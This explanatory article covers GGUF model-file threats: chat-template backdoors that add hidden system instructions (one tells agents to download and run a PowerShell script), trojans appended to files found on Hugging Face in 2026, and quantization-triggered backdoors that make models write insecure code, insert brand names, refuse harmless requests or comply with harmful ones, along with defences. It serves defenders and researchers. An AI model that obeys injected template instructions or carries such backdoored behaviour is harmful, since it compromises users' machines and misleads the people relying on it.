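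Comparing the template with the provider's own is more promising. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes, scores their similarity and shows any lines that changed. An inserted block stands out in this comparison, even if a reader could easily miss it in the full template. Elliott recommends comparing the exact bytes with a saved, known-good copy, because an attacker can write instructions in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen.

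The weakness of comparing a chat template with the original is that legitimate edits, such as a company's own safety rules, can raise false alarms. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson compared the templates that repositories displayed with those in the files. The differences were mostly in style or structure, and none appeared malicious. A hub that blocked every changed template would therefore block a lot of legitimate work. False alarms are much less of a problem for one person checking one model, who can read a few changed lines in minutes. The comparison also requires a trustworthy original in the same template language, and Ollama's own library uses a different one.

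Users can also bypass the bundled template. llama.cpp's server program can load a template from a separate file, which is how the researchers loaded the altered one in their shopping experiment. If a user loads the provider's template this way, the one inside the GGUF file has no effect. However, the user loses any repairs the packager made, which can matter for tool use, and has to apply the setting wherever the model runs.

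Hubs could scan templates for patterns typical of a backdoor. According to Fogel and colleagues, an altered template usually loops over the messages, checks the user's text for a specific string and then adds something to the system prompt. Legitimate templates do each of these things, but they seldom combine all of them with text containing commands, a web address or instructions to keep something secret. To avoid detection, an attacker can encode the trigger phrase or spread the logic over several parts of the template without breaking the backdoor.

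*Canary*, a 2026 audit of more than 130,000 templates on Hugging Face, flagged 24. Twenty contained code meant to run commands on the user's machine, and four only manipulated the model's output. All 24 were judged true positives, but nobody knows how many disguised templates the scan missed.

Hodgkinson's survey covered about 156,000 models in January 2026 and found no malicious templates, but it narrowed the collection to roughly 50 unique templates before anyone reviewed them. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) counted around 2,600 distinct templates at about the same time. The two counts must have used different rules for when similar templates count as the same, so Hodgkinson's survey could have grouped a template containing a ten-line backdoor with a clean one and missed it.

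Asking another language model to read the template hasn't worked well so far. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o 40 altered templates, five times each, and it flagged them in only 15 of 200 attempts. The hidden instructions were rules for sorting text into categories, which don't look dangerous out of context. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better, particularly at spotting an instruction to steal something.

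### What Hugging Face and LM Studio did

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that it did not consider this a vulnerability, only a matter of how the site displays templates. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the report in future designs. Pillar contacted LM Studio on 20 June, and LM Studio replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

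Hugging Face was right that its systems worked as designed and that anyone could open each file's header, but showing one template for ten files encourages users to trust the other nine. LM Studio's answer is harder to defend, because it made users responsible for reviewing something its own search screen didn't show them.

Little seems to have changed since. In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still listed no template scan, and Wang and colleagues had independently found that the hub's checks missed their altered templates. In October, Elliott was still warning that a repository's page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. The two researchers who spoke at the OWASP conference have proposed a standard way to list and sign templates separately. Fogel and colleagues' 2026 paper records no commitment from LM Studio to a fix.

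Hugging Face does act on individual files. By 29 November 2026, it had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün had reported two days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Those files had already passed the hub's normal checks, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

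## Have malicious GGUF files been found, and can opening one infect a computer?

Yes, malicious GGUF files have appeared on Hugging Face. In November 2026 Düzgün, of the security project Malspark, found five repositories of them. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Loading these files did nothing unless someone ran a command that the model printed, or let an agent run one. Opening a file can infect a computer by itself only if the program that reads the file has a flaw, as some programs have had.

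### The November 2026 attacks

On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). Their weights came to 2.56 petabytes, too much to download, so the scan read only the beginnings and ends of files. It examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious results by hand and set aside samples uploaded for research or security testing, which left five repositories from two accounts.

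*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an account called timdedid uploaded three malicious GGUF files on 21 and 22 November. They were identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, advertised to people who work in security. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with access to PowerShell, a Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody knows what it would have installed. KIberblick points out that the attack also depended on the model obeying and on the agent having permission to run the command. A model with only 1.7 billion weights might well get the tool call wrong.

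The other account, Mir2k, was new. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), it created fourteen repositories on 22 November, twelve of them empty. The empty ones were named after popular or expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. Local Model Watch suggests that the attacker was preparing to fill them when those models came out. Official GGUF versions often come later, so the attacker's files could have been available first.

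Mir2k's other two repositories received working models on 22 and 24 November. Their chat templates were unaltered, but each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program called "ollie" attached to the end. On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates added a French system message that made the model begin every reply with a line of PowerShell. Running that line would extract the hidden program from the user's copy of the model file and start it. The first version of the line looked for the model in one fixed folder. The second searched the user's whole profile, presumably because many people keep their models elsewhere.

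Once running, ollie steals passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, though it can't read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the screen, and mines the currency Monero when the computer is idle. It restarts every ten minutes, and ending its process crashes Windows. Most of the file is a copy of Tor, software that hides the location of the attacker's server. Düzgün analysed the program without running it, so these details describe what ollie was built to do. At least one feature, meant to bypass Windows' request for administrator approval, is broken.

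Putting a command at the top of every reply is a crude trick, and someone who asks for a recipe and gets a line of PowerShell has good reason to be suspicious. But some users might take it for a setup step, because people who run local models are used to pasting commands into a terminal and to seeing models print odd text.

All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, whose weights somebody has altered so that they refuse fewer requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. These models make good bait because the original provider rarely publishes an uncensored version. Users therefore usually can't follow the standard advice to prefer the official file, and have to trust whoever altered the weights.

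### Downloads are not victims

By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,488 and 458, and the three timdedid copies for a total of 482. The title of Düzgün's article refers to "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person, or their software, may download a model several times.

Most people who downloaded one of the malicious models were probably not infected. The trojan runs only on Windows, and only after someone runs the command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before the template change has the trojan on disk but has never seen the command. The timdedid models were dangerous only to people who connected them to an agent with PowerShell. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

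The download figures are odd. The total was 1,502 when Düzgün ran the scan and rose by 926 within a day, mostly from the Mir2k models. Faisal mentions a separate check on 28 November that found 2,807 downloads. Real users or automated downloads, including the attacker's own, could have caused the rise.

Download counts and likes prove little about whether a repository is safe. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a Python script in the repository that fetched password-stealing malware. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. It also reports suspicions that both numbers were inflated.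 Six more repositories had a similar script, and several of them had "GGUF" in their names. The malicious code was in the script, not in a model file, so checking a GGUF file would not have protected a user who followed the instructions that came with it.

### What happened to the files

Faisal reports that Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories by 28 November for breaking its content policy. This did not affect copies already downloaded or hosted on other hubs. On 29 November KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads. KIberblick requested only the manifest, not the model, and the digest it listed matched that of the malicious file Düzgün had described. ThreatRoundup's summary of 2 December lists the Ollama copy and mentions no removal.

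The matching digest proves that Ollama was distributing the same file, but not that the attack worked there. Ollama's registry can supply its own template, in which case the malicious one inside the GGUF file might never run. It would run if somebody opened the downloaded file in another program.

Nearly all the coverage is based on Düzgün's article. Local Model Watch marked the story as unconfirmed because Hugging Face had not publicly verified the findings. KIberblick's manifest check and the disabling of all five repositories independently support the claim that the files existed and were harmful. The description of ollie comes from one researcher's analysis, though Düzgün published file hashes and detection rules that others can use to test it.

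### How a model file can carry a program

A runtime can calculate from the tensor table where the weights end. llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts they need and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can append a whole program there, and the model will load and answer exactly as before. The change in file size is hard to notice, because a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 5.4 GB in Q4_K_M and ollie adds roughly 0.2% to that.

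Safetensors, a common format for full-precision weights, does not permit this. Its loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly, so a model with a program attached wouldn't open. GGUF runtimes could make almost the same check, allowing for a few bytes of padding, and Düzgün wants runtimes and hubs to do so. That would stop only half of the Mir2k attack. The other half, altering the chat template, is also possible with safetensors models, which keep their templates in a separate file.

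Antivirus programs did not flag the files while they were online. One of the Mir2k models had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other model, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that scanners recognise. KIberblick notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's own virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Most GGUF files of a 9-billion-weight model are much larger.

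Düzgün also showed, in laboratory tests, other places where data can hide:

- The metadata can set a much larger alignment than the usual 32 bytes. This stretches the padding before the weights to several megabytes, which can hold anything.
- One file can be both a valid GGUF model and a valid ZIP archive. A runtime loads it as a model, and Python can load program code from the same file.
- In Q8_0, an 8-bit type, each block has one scale and 32 codes. If the scale is zero, every weight in the block comes back as zero whatever the codes are, so the codes can store 32 bytes of something else.

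Hidden data in any of these places is as inert as ollie was. Something outside the model has to extract it and run it.

Düzgün's free tool, *gguf-radar*, looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running anything. It can scan files on Hugging Face without downloading them in full and rebuild a file without the hidden data, leaving the weights unchanged. So it would presumably also keep a program stored in the low bits of ordinary weights, a method researchers demonstrated in 2021 under the name EvilModel. KIberblick had not tried the tool and recommended reading its code first and running it in isolation, because its repository was only two days old.

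### Why one inspection was not enough

Suppose a company had reviewed the first Mir2k model on 23 November and approved the repository by name. The chat template would have matched the original, and the model would have behaved normally in any test. But an employee who downloaded the model on 27 November would have received a file with the malicious template. An attacker can also restore the clean template after a few days, so that anyone who investigates later finds nothing wrong.

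KIberblick advises teams to record the exact version and hash of a file they have checked, distribute that copy internally and repeat the check for every new version. This would have kept out the malicious template but not the trojan, which was in the file from the start, so everyone in the company would have had an inactive copy of the trojan. A reviewer who compared the file's size with its tensor table would have noticed the extra 11 MB on the first day.

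### Why other surveys found fewer attacks, or more

Several people have searched Hugging Face's GGUF files on a large scale, with results that seem to contradict each other.

| Survey | Period | What it covered | Part of each file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) | May 2024 | over 116,000 models | header | 1 dangerous, a researcher's demonstration |
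| Hodgkinson | January 2026 | about 156,000 models | first 20 MB or so | no attacks |
| *Canary*, first count | 2026 | 185,000 models, over 130,000 templates | header | 24 templates |
| *c4nary*, later count by the same tool | 2026 | 192,032 repositories, 137,698 templates | header | 28 repositories |
| Düzgün | 26 November 2026 | 226,310 repositories, 572,184 templates | header and end | 5 repositories |

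Much of the difference comes from what each survey counted as malicious. *Canary*'s web page lists 24 "malicious templates". The later release notes in *c4nary* list 28, of which 24 contain code meant to run on the user's machine and four manipulate the model's output. The notes also describe all 28 as resembling tests, demonstrations or research, and Düzgün removed samples of this kind before counting. The counts of 28 dangerous templates and five actual attacks are therefore compatible, and neither is an update of the other.

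No earlier survey reported the five repositories because the two accounts uploaded them on 21 November or later. But some of those surveys would have missed part of the attack anyway. Hodgkinson, who wrote the Splunk survey, downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file and could not have seen a program at the end. *Canary* never reads the weights, and its remote scans stop at the header. The Splunk survey is still useful evidence that template attacks weren't common in January, though its review used about 50 templates to represent the whole collection.

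*Canary*'s later count also checked only one representative file per repository, so it could have missed an attack that altered only the Q4_K_M version if the tool had picked another size. The developer reports no false positives, meaning that, by the developer's own review, every flagged template contained something dangerous. That claim doesn't cover templates the tool missed, and according to the release notes, a hidden instruction worded to avoid the tool's list of suspicious phrases will get through. The Mir2k template might have received only a warning, because *Canary* reserves its most serious rating for instructions tied to a trigger in the user's message, and Mir2k's instruction applied to every conversation.

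In its 2024 analysis, Hugging Face looked only for templates that exploited a newly published flaw. It searched for suspicious strings and ran templates in a sandbox. About 70 models looked suspicious at first, but all but one turned out to be harmless. The analysis would have missed a template that quietly asked a model for wrong answers, because such a template doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

Düzgün's scan is the broadest of the five and the only one that checked the ends of files. It found about one malicious repository for every 45,000 that held GGUF files. This rate is a minimum, because the scan could detect only the methods it was designed to look for, and an attacker who labelled an upload as a security demonstration might have passed the manual review. Scans of templates and trailing bytes also cannot detect a model whose weights someone has retrained to misbehave.

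### When the program reading the file has a flaw

None of the attacks described so far exploits a bug in the runtime, so updating llama.cpp or LM Studio would not have stopped them. But the 24 templates with executable code in *Canary*'s later count resemble attacks on the flaw CVE-2024-34359, and they can take over a computer only if the program that opens them is vulnerable.

That flaw was in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The package ran the model file's Jinja chat template without a sandbox. Jinja templates can reach Python's own functions if nothing prevents it, so an attacker could write a template that ran any command the user could run, without the user copying or approving anything. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10.

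The package's developers fixed it in version 0.2.72 in May 2024 by running templates in a sandbox. The fix came from retr0reg, according to the changelog in Safety CLI's *PyPi* (2024), and retr0reg had also made the one dangerous model that Hugging Face found that month. The security company JFrog writes that malicious templates cannot run code in this or later versions, or in other GGUF programs such as Ollama. C++ runtimes, including llama.cpp, process templates with a limited engine that doesn't use Python. The remaining danger is mostly in old installations, such as an application built in early 2024 and never updated.

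### How a false number can corrupt memory

A GGUF header contains lengths and counts, such as the number of metadata entries, the length of each name and the dimensions of each tensor. The program loading the file uses these numbers to decide how much memory to reserve, but whoever writes the file can set them to anything.

Suppose a program needs 16 bytes for each metadata entry, and multiplies the count in the header by 16 to find out how much memory to reserve. It stores the result as a 64-bit number, which can be at most $2^{64}-1$. Anything larger wraps around and starts again from zero, like a car's mileage counter. If the header claims $2^{60}+1$ entries, the correct result is

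$$16 \times (2^{60}+1) = 2^{64}+16$$

but the program gets 16. It reserves room for one entry and then starts writing a long list of them. The second entry already lands in memory that belongs to something else. Usually the program crashes. If the attacker can control what gets overwritten and with what, the program may end up running the attacker's code, and this can happen while the file is still loading.

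Researchers reported memory flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF reader in 2024 and 2025, and its developers fixed them. The bug report *GGUF Python Reader* explains that this C++ reader now rejects string lengths and array counts above about a billion, but that a separate Python reader lacked these limits. A file of only 44 bytes with false numbers in its header could make the Python reader use up the computer's memory or loop endlessly. This wouldn't give an attacker control of the computer, but it is a problem because people use Python tools to inspect files they don't yet trust.

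False sizes can also expose data. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post that an AI agent wrote for Suiche's blog, describes a flaw in Ollama known as CVE-2026-7482. When Ollama converted a model to another precision, it relied on the tensor sizes in the header without checking that the file contained that much data. In the post's example, the header lists a tensor with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bytes, but the file has only 256 bytes for it. Ollama reads the other 7,936 bytes from whatever comes next in its memory, which might include passwords, access keys or other people's conversations. It then saves those bytes in the new model as if they were weights.

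An attacker steals this data by sending a fake model to an Ollama server that is open to the internet, then having the server convert it and upload the result to a registry the attacker controls. The post estimates that about 300,000 servers were exposed. Downloading and running a model at home does not trigger this attack. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1. llama.cpp's C++ reader never had it, because it tracks how many bytes remain in the file and does not read past them.

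Criminals have already used fake models to attack Ollama servers. In Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's AI model, analyses Linux malware whose recent versions, seen since mid-November 2026, can act as a model registry. A server that downloads the registry's fake model writes a cryptocurrency-mining library outside Ollama's model folder, because the model's file names lead there. The attack exploits how Ollama handles file names during a download, before it reads any weights. The malware looks for servers that strangers can reach over the internet, so people who run Ollama only for themselves can avoid this attack by keeping it closed to outside connections.

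## Can a model be harmless at full precision and harmful once quantized?

Yes, an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well in tests but turns harmful when somebody quantizes it in the ordinary way, which is called a quantization-conditioned attack. The attacker builds the flaw into the original model. The person who quantizes it is honest and makes a faithful GGUF file, so comparing that file with the published original turns up nothing wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues prepared such models for the k-quant types that most people download. One of them wrote secure code 99.9% of the time at full precision and 20.0% as a Q4_K_M file.

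### How rounding can hide a second behaviour

The attack works because many different full-precision models quantize to the same file. With the simple rounding in the four-weight example, an attacker can set the third weight anywhere from 0.075 to 0.125 without changing the quantized file.

Changing one of a model's billions of weights makes almost no difference to its behaviour, but small changes to many weights can add up. The model multiplies each weight by an input and sums thousands of these products at a time. If a sum contains 1,000 weights with inputs of 1, and each weight shifts by 0.02 in the same direction, the sum changes by 20, which can easily change which word the model picks next.

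Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, put this formally. If $Q$ is the quantization method and $W$ the model's weights, the originals that share its quantized copy are

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(W)=\{\,W' : Q(W')=Q(W)\,\}$$

With simple rounding and fixed scales, each weight can take any value within its own interval, regardless of the other weights, without changing the quantized model. Dardini and colleagues prove that two full-precision models that round to the same quantized model can behave differently. The proof needs only one weight that has room to move and affects the output. Moving it changes the full-precision model's scores slightly, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers. This shows that a difference is possible, but an attacker still has to make it large and useful.

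The attack has three steps. First, the attacker trains the model to misbehave both at full precision and after quantization. Next, the attacker quantizes it and works out how far each weight can move without changing its quantized value. Finally, the attacker retrains the full-precision model on good examples, pushing any weight that leaves its range back inside. The finished model behaves well at full precision but still quantizes to the harmful one.

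In this attack, quantization is the trigger, and the harmful behaviour can then appear in any conversation, whereas a backdoor in a chat template usually activates only when the conversation contains a certain phrase. Someone who tests only the full-precision model could try thousands of prompts without seeing the harmful behaviour.

### From image classifiers to language models

*Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) credits Tian and colleagues with the first attack that takes effect only after a model is quantized, which targeted image classifiers. Even after quantization, a tampered classifier misbehaved only when the image contained a visual trigger, such as a small patch. Early attackers trained the harmless full-precision model and its harmful quantized version together. Ma and colleagues found this unstable and instead planted the harmful behaviour first, then removed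 it from the full-precision model under constraints.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues adapted that method to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They attacked LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, three simple quantization methods that store most weights in 8 or 4 bits. In each, the largest weight in a block sets the scale for the whole block. If the attacker leaves that weight unchanged, the scale can't change, and the range for every other weight is easy to calculate. The range extends from the weight's code halfway to the neighbouring code on each side. As long as every weight stays in its range, the quantized model is certain to be identical to the harmful one.

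StarCoder-3b, a programming model with 3 billion weights, originally wrote secure code in 70.5% of tests. The prepared version did so in 82.6% of tests at full precision but only 2.8% with LLM.int8(). The team also attacked Phi-3-mini to make it mention McDonald's in its answers, and Microsoft's safety training did not prevent this. The attacked model mentioned McDonald's 0.27% of the time at full precision and 72.3% of the time in 8 bits.

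Some models are easier to attack than others because their larger weights lead to larger scales, which leave wider ranges for the attacker to use. Phi-2's ranges were almost twice as wide as StarCoder-1b's, and the gap in code security between its full-precision and quantized versions was also larger, at up to 80.1 percentage points compared with 56.3 for StarCoder-1b.

### Why k-quants looked harder to attack

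In a k-quant, the scale depends on every weight in the block, so changing one weight can affect how the tool rounds all the others.

In the four-weight example, the regression gave a scale of 0.0501 and a minimum of −0.2957 when the third weight was 0.12. If an attacker changes that weight to 0.11, the scale becomes 0.0500 and the minimum becomes −0.2978. A real block has many more weights, and most of them change at once during the retraining. Nobody can calculate an exact range for each weight separately, so the 2024 method doesn't work.

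Egashira and colleagues found that the ranges needn't be exact, and derived them from the rounding error instead. In the example, 0.12 comes back as 0.105 after the scale search, so the attacker lets the weight move only between those two values. Moving it toward 0.105 makes the existing codes fit better, so the tool will usually choose them again. When the weight moves to 0.11, the scale changes slightly, but the four codes are still 0, 7, 8 and 15. The final rounding of the scales often removes such small changes.

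This method does not guarantee that the quantized codes stay the same, but when the stored scales were unchanged, about 80% of the codes were too, which was enough to preserve the harmful behaviour. The researchers also froze the weights that most influence the scales, leaving roughly 75% to 82% of the weights free to change. On LLM.int8() and NF4, where they could calculate both exact and approximate ranges, the approximate ones were three to four times narrower on average. This leaves the attacker less room to adjust the weights, but still enough to hide the behaviour at full precision.

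An attacker doesn't know whether a user will choose a 3-bit or 5-bit file, but can prepare a model for several quantization types at once by keeping each weight inside the ranges for all of them. If one type allows a weight only to increase and another allows it only to decrease, the weight can't change at all. The researchers therefore widened the ranges a little, accepting that more codes would change.

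### What happened to Llama 3.1 8B

The experiments covered two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used nine k-quant types, from Q2_K to Q6_K, and tried to produce three kinds of harm:

- **Insecure code.** The model writes programs with security holes. The researchers counted how many of its answers passed a check by CodeQL, a program that looks for such holes.
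- **Brand names.** The model mentions McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions.
- **Needless refusals.** The model turns down harmless requests and gives a plausible excuse. Another language model judged which answers were refusals.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the attacker aimed only at Q4_K_M. Each row is a separately prepared model.

| Behaviour | Clean model, full precision | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, Q4_K_M |
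|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers with the brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Needless refusals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the attack. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the clean model scored 65.9%. The model built to write insecure code once quantized scored 65.7% at full precision and 64.6% at Q4_K_M, a drop that most people would accept as a normal effect of quantization.

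Users would soon notice a chatbot that mentions a burger chain in nearly every answer. If a model refused a quarter of requests, they might mistake the refusals for damage from compression. Insecure code is the most worrying of the three harms, because the program runs and its author may never look for the vulnerability.

The 88.7% reported for insecure code in the paper's abstract is a gap between two security rates, not the share of attacks that succeeded. It matches the difference between 100.0% at full precision and 11.3% at Q3_K_S, in a model prepared for all nine quantization types at once. The gap is partly due to the retraining, which made the full-precision model more secure than the clean one. At Q4_K_M, the prepared model's security rate is 79.9 percentage points lower than at full precision, but only 51.5 points lower than the clean model's. The 51.5-point difference is a fairer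 measure of the harm to a user, though it compares a quantized model with a full-precision one.

Preparing one model for all nine quantization types weakened the attack but did not stop it. At Q4_K_M, such a model wrote secure code 36.1% of the time, named the brand in 77.1% of answers and refused 23.4% of requests.

The same method can also undo safety training. The researchers prepared four small chat models to comply with harmful requests after quantization. The models complied with between 0% and 14.7% of these requests at full precision and between 75.0% and 93.7% at Q4_K_M.

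The attack carried over only partly to two quantization methods outside GGUF. HQQ works from the weights alone, as the k-quants in these experiments did, while GPTQ also uses sample text. On the smallest Qwen model at 4 bits, the results were:

| Method | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | Brand name, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 89.2% | 12.5% | 40.2% |
| HQQ | 88.4% | 13.0% | 1.3% |
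| GPTQ | 96.0% | 42.6% | 1.1% |

The insecure code largely survived, especially with HQQ, but the brand name almost disappeared. The attack had not been adapted to either method, so these figures are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### Attacks published in 2026

A year later, *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira et al., 2026) described an attack that works on GPTQ. It uses outliers, which are weights far larger than their neighbours. Suppose a quantization method has codes from −7 to 7 and sets its step size from the largest weight in the block. If that weight is 0.45, the step size is about 0.064, and a weight of 0.12 gets the code 2. If the attacker changes the 0.45 to 10, the step size grows to about 1.4, and neighbours of −0.30, 0.05 and 0.12 all round to zero.

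The attacker can therefore choose which groups of weights will disappear during quantization, and train the full-precision model to behave well only while they are present. The attacker doesn't need to predict a safe range for each weight. Zhan and colleagues report high success rates on GPTQ, the similar method AWQ, and GGUF's I-quants, a family of quantization types that earlier attacks had failed to compromise.

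Others have made the original attack stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) trains the model to widen the gap between its preference for harmful answers and its preference for good ones. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared this attack with the 2024 one on Qwen2.5-3B. The brand name appeared in 76.4% of answers with the newer attack and 22.0% with the older one, averaged over three simple quantization methods.

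The range of targets has also grown. Dardini and colleagues attacked models that translate English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the prepared models made no measured errors in telling friendly forces from hostile ones, but after quantization they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were artificial and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attack to agents.

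*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a published adapter, a small set of extra weights that people add to a model to give it a new skill or style. The attacker doesn't modify the original model or need to know how the user will quantize it. Downloading the model from its real provider doesn't protect a user who then adds the attacker's adapter.

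### How realistic is the threat?

An attacker who can't break into Qwen's or Meta's own repository has to publish a modified model and persuade people to use it. A prepared model might attract users because the retraining can raise its full-precision scores. Somebody choosing a programming model by its security rating would pick the prepared Llama (99.9%) over the clean one (71.5%). Attackers are also likely to use "uncensored" models, which were the bait in the November attacks.

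Anyone who can publish a model can also upload a bad GGUF file directly, which takes much less work than planting the behaviour in the original model. But planting it in the original has advantages for a patient attacker. Well-known quantizers may convert the model themselves and lend it their reputation. Every later conversion to a targeted type can carry the same behaviour, and an exact rebuild of the file will match because the quantizer converted the model faithfully.

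The experiments used small models. The largest in *Mind the Gap* has 8 billion weights, and in 2024 the researchers left out models with 70 billion because they lacked the computing power. This is only partly reassuring, because small models are the ones that fit on a laptop. Attacking a model that small doesn't take long either. The retraining that hid the behaviour in StarCoder-1b took under an hour and a half.

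It is less certain that the attack survives the choices real quantizers make. The main experiments in *Mind the Gap* treat k-quants as a method that uses no sample text. Many quantizers use an importance matrix built from sample text, which changes the scale search in a way the attacker can't fully predict. The outlier attack may be less sensitive to this, since a huge weight stretches the scale whatever the sample text. Dardini and colleagues found that a model prepared for one quantization method sometimes stays harmful under another, and that the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether it does.

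Liu and Tsai ran the code from *Mind the Gap* on a model with 0.5 billion weights but did not get a working attack. This was a preliminary run on a model smaller than any in the original study, so it suggests that the attack takes some skill to set up, not that it fails in general. Other teams have had more success with the simpler methods. Seo and colleagues reproduced the 2024 attack on four models, and in the jailbreak version the quantized models complied with 82% to 89% of harmful requests.

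None of these studies reports a case outside the laboratory, but the large scans of Hugging Face could not have detected one. For now, a changed chat template is the more likely danger, since attackers have already used one.

### Can a quantizer disarm a prepared model?

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the full-precision weights before quantizing them. The attack depends on quantization rounding the weights to the same values as the harmful model's. Noise pushes many weights across a rounding boundary, so they round to different values. Egashira and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a Phi-2 model prepared to write insecure code, then quantized it with LLM.int8().

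| Noise added (standard deviation) | Secure code after quantization | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Adding the right amount of noise to the weights removes the attack with almost no loss in performance, but a tenth as much does little and ten times as much ruins the model. This is consistent with the width of the ranges, which averaged 0.00075 for Phi-2. Noise of 0.001 moves many weights out of their ranges, while noise of 0.0001 moves few.

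Noise also works on k-quants, but the best amount depends on the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 already made the model noticeably worse. The researchers found these values by testing several on models they had attacked themselves. A quantizer who doesn't know whether a model is dangerous, or in what way, can't tune the noise this way. They could add as much noise as possible without hurting ordinary benchmark scores too much, but that may not be enough.

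Another approach changes the rounding. Li and colleagues observed that the weights with large rounding errors contribute most to the attack. Rounding these weights the other way also adds the least error. For example, a weight 8.4 steps above the minimum normally gets the code 8, with an error of 0.4 steps, and giving it 9 instead raises the error only to 0.6. In a test on an 8-bit image classifier, reversing the rounding for the 10% of weights with the largest errors nearly eliminated the attack. At 4 bits, the same change could badly damage accuracy.

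The EFRAP defence learns which weights to round in the opposite direction while keeping each layer's output close to what it was. It was built for image classifiers, which process each picture once. A language model feeds each new token back into its next calculation, so small errors can build up over a long answer.

*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, QuantGuard, adjusts the full-precision weights so that critical ones round differently, without changing the quantization tool. In tests on six models, it reduced harmful behaviour to about the level of a clean model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes QVec, which estimates how quantization shifts the weights overall and counteracts that shift.

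Seo and colleagues tested these defences side by side and added their own, ReQOR. It runs about 50 harmless prompts through the model before and after quantization and compares what each part of the model calculates. It then stores a correction for the main differences, which the user loads alongside the quantized model. A compact version needs about 3% more memory, while the full version needs about 74% more.

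The first column of results below is for a jailbreak, the most successful of nine range-based attacks on Qwen2.5-3B. The second is an average over eight successful outlier attacks on several models. Both show how often the harmful behaviour still appeared.

| Defence | Range-based attack | Outlier attack | Change in MMLU score, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 68.2% | – |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.2% | 58.7% | −0.5 points |
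| QVec | 0.0% | 65.6% | −5.6 points |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 69.4% | +0.4 points |
| ReQOR, compact | 2.4% | 6.9% | +1.7 points |
| ReQOR, full | 0.0% | 0.3% | +3.0 points |

Noise, QVec and QuantGuard almost eliminated the range-based attack on this model but did little against the outlier attack. Nudging weights or reversing their rounding can't help much when one huge neighbouring weight makes the quantization step so large that the others all round to zero. QuantGuard also did poorly against one range-based attack, leaving a 63% jailbreak rate on a Gemma model.

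ReQOR did much better against outliers, but its inventors chose the tests, and none of the attackers had designed their models to evade it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could keep the differences small on the harmless prompts ReQOR uses to detect them. Their main tests, like QuantGuard's, used INT8, NF4 and FP4. Of the defences in the table, only noise has published results on k-quants, so a GGUF quantizer would be relying on the others without direct evidence.

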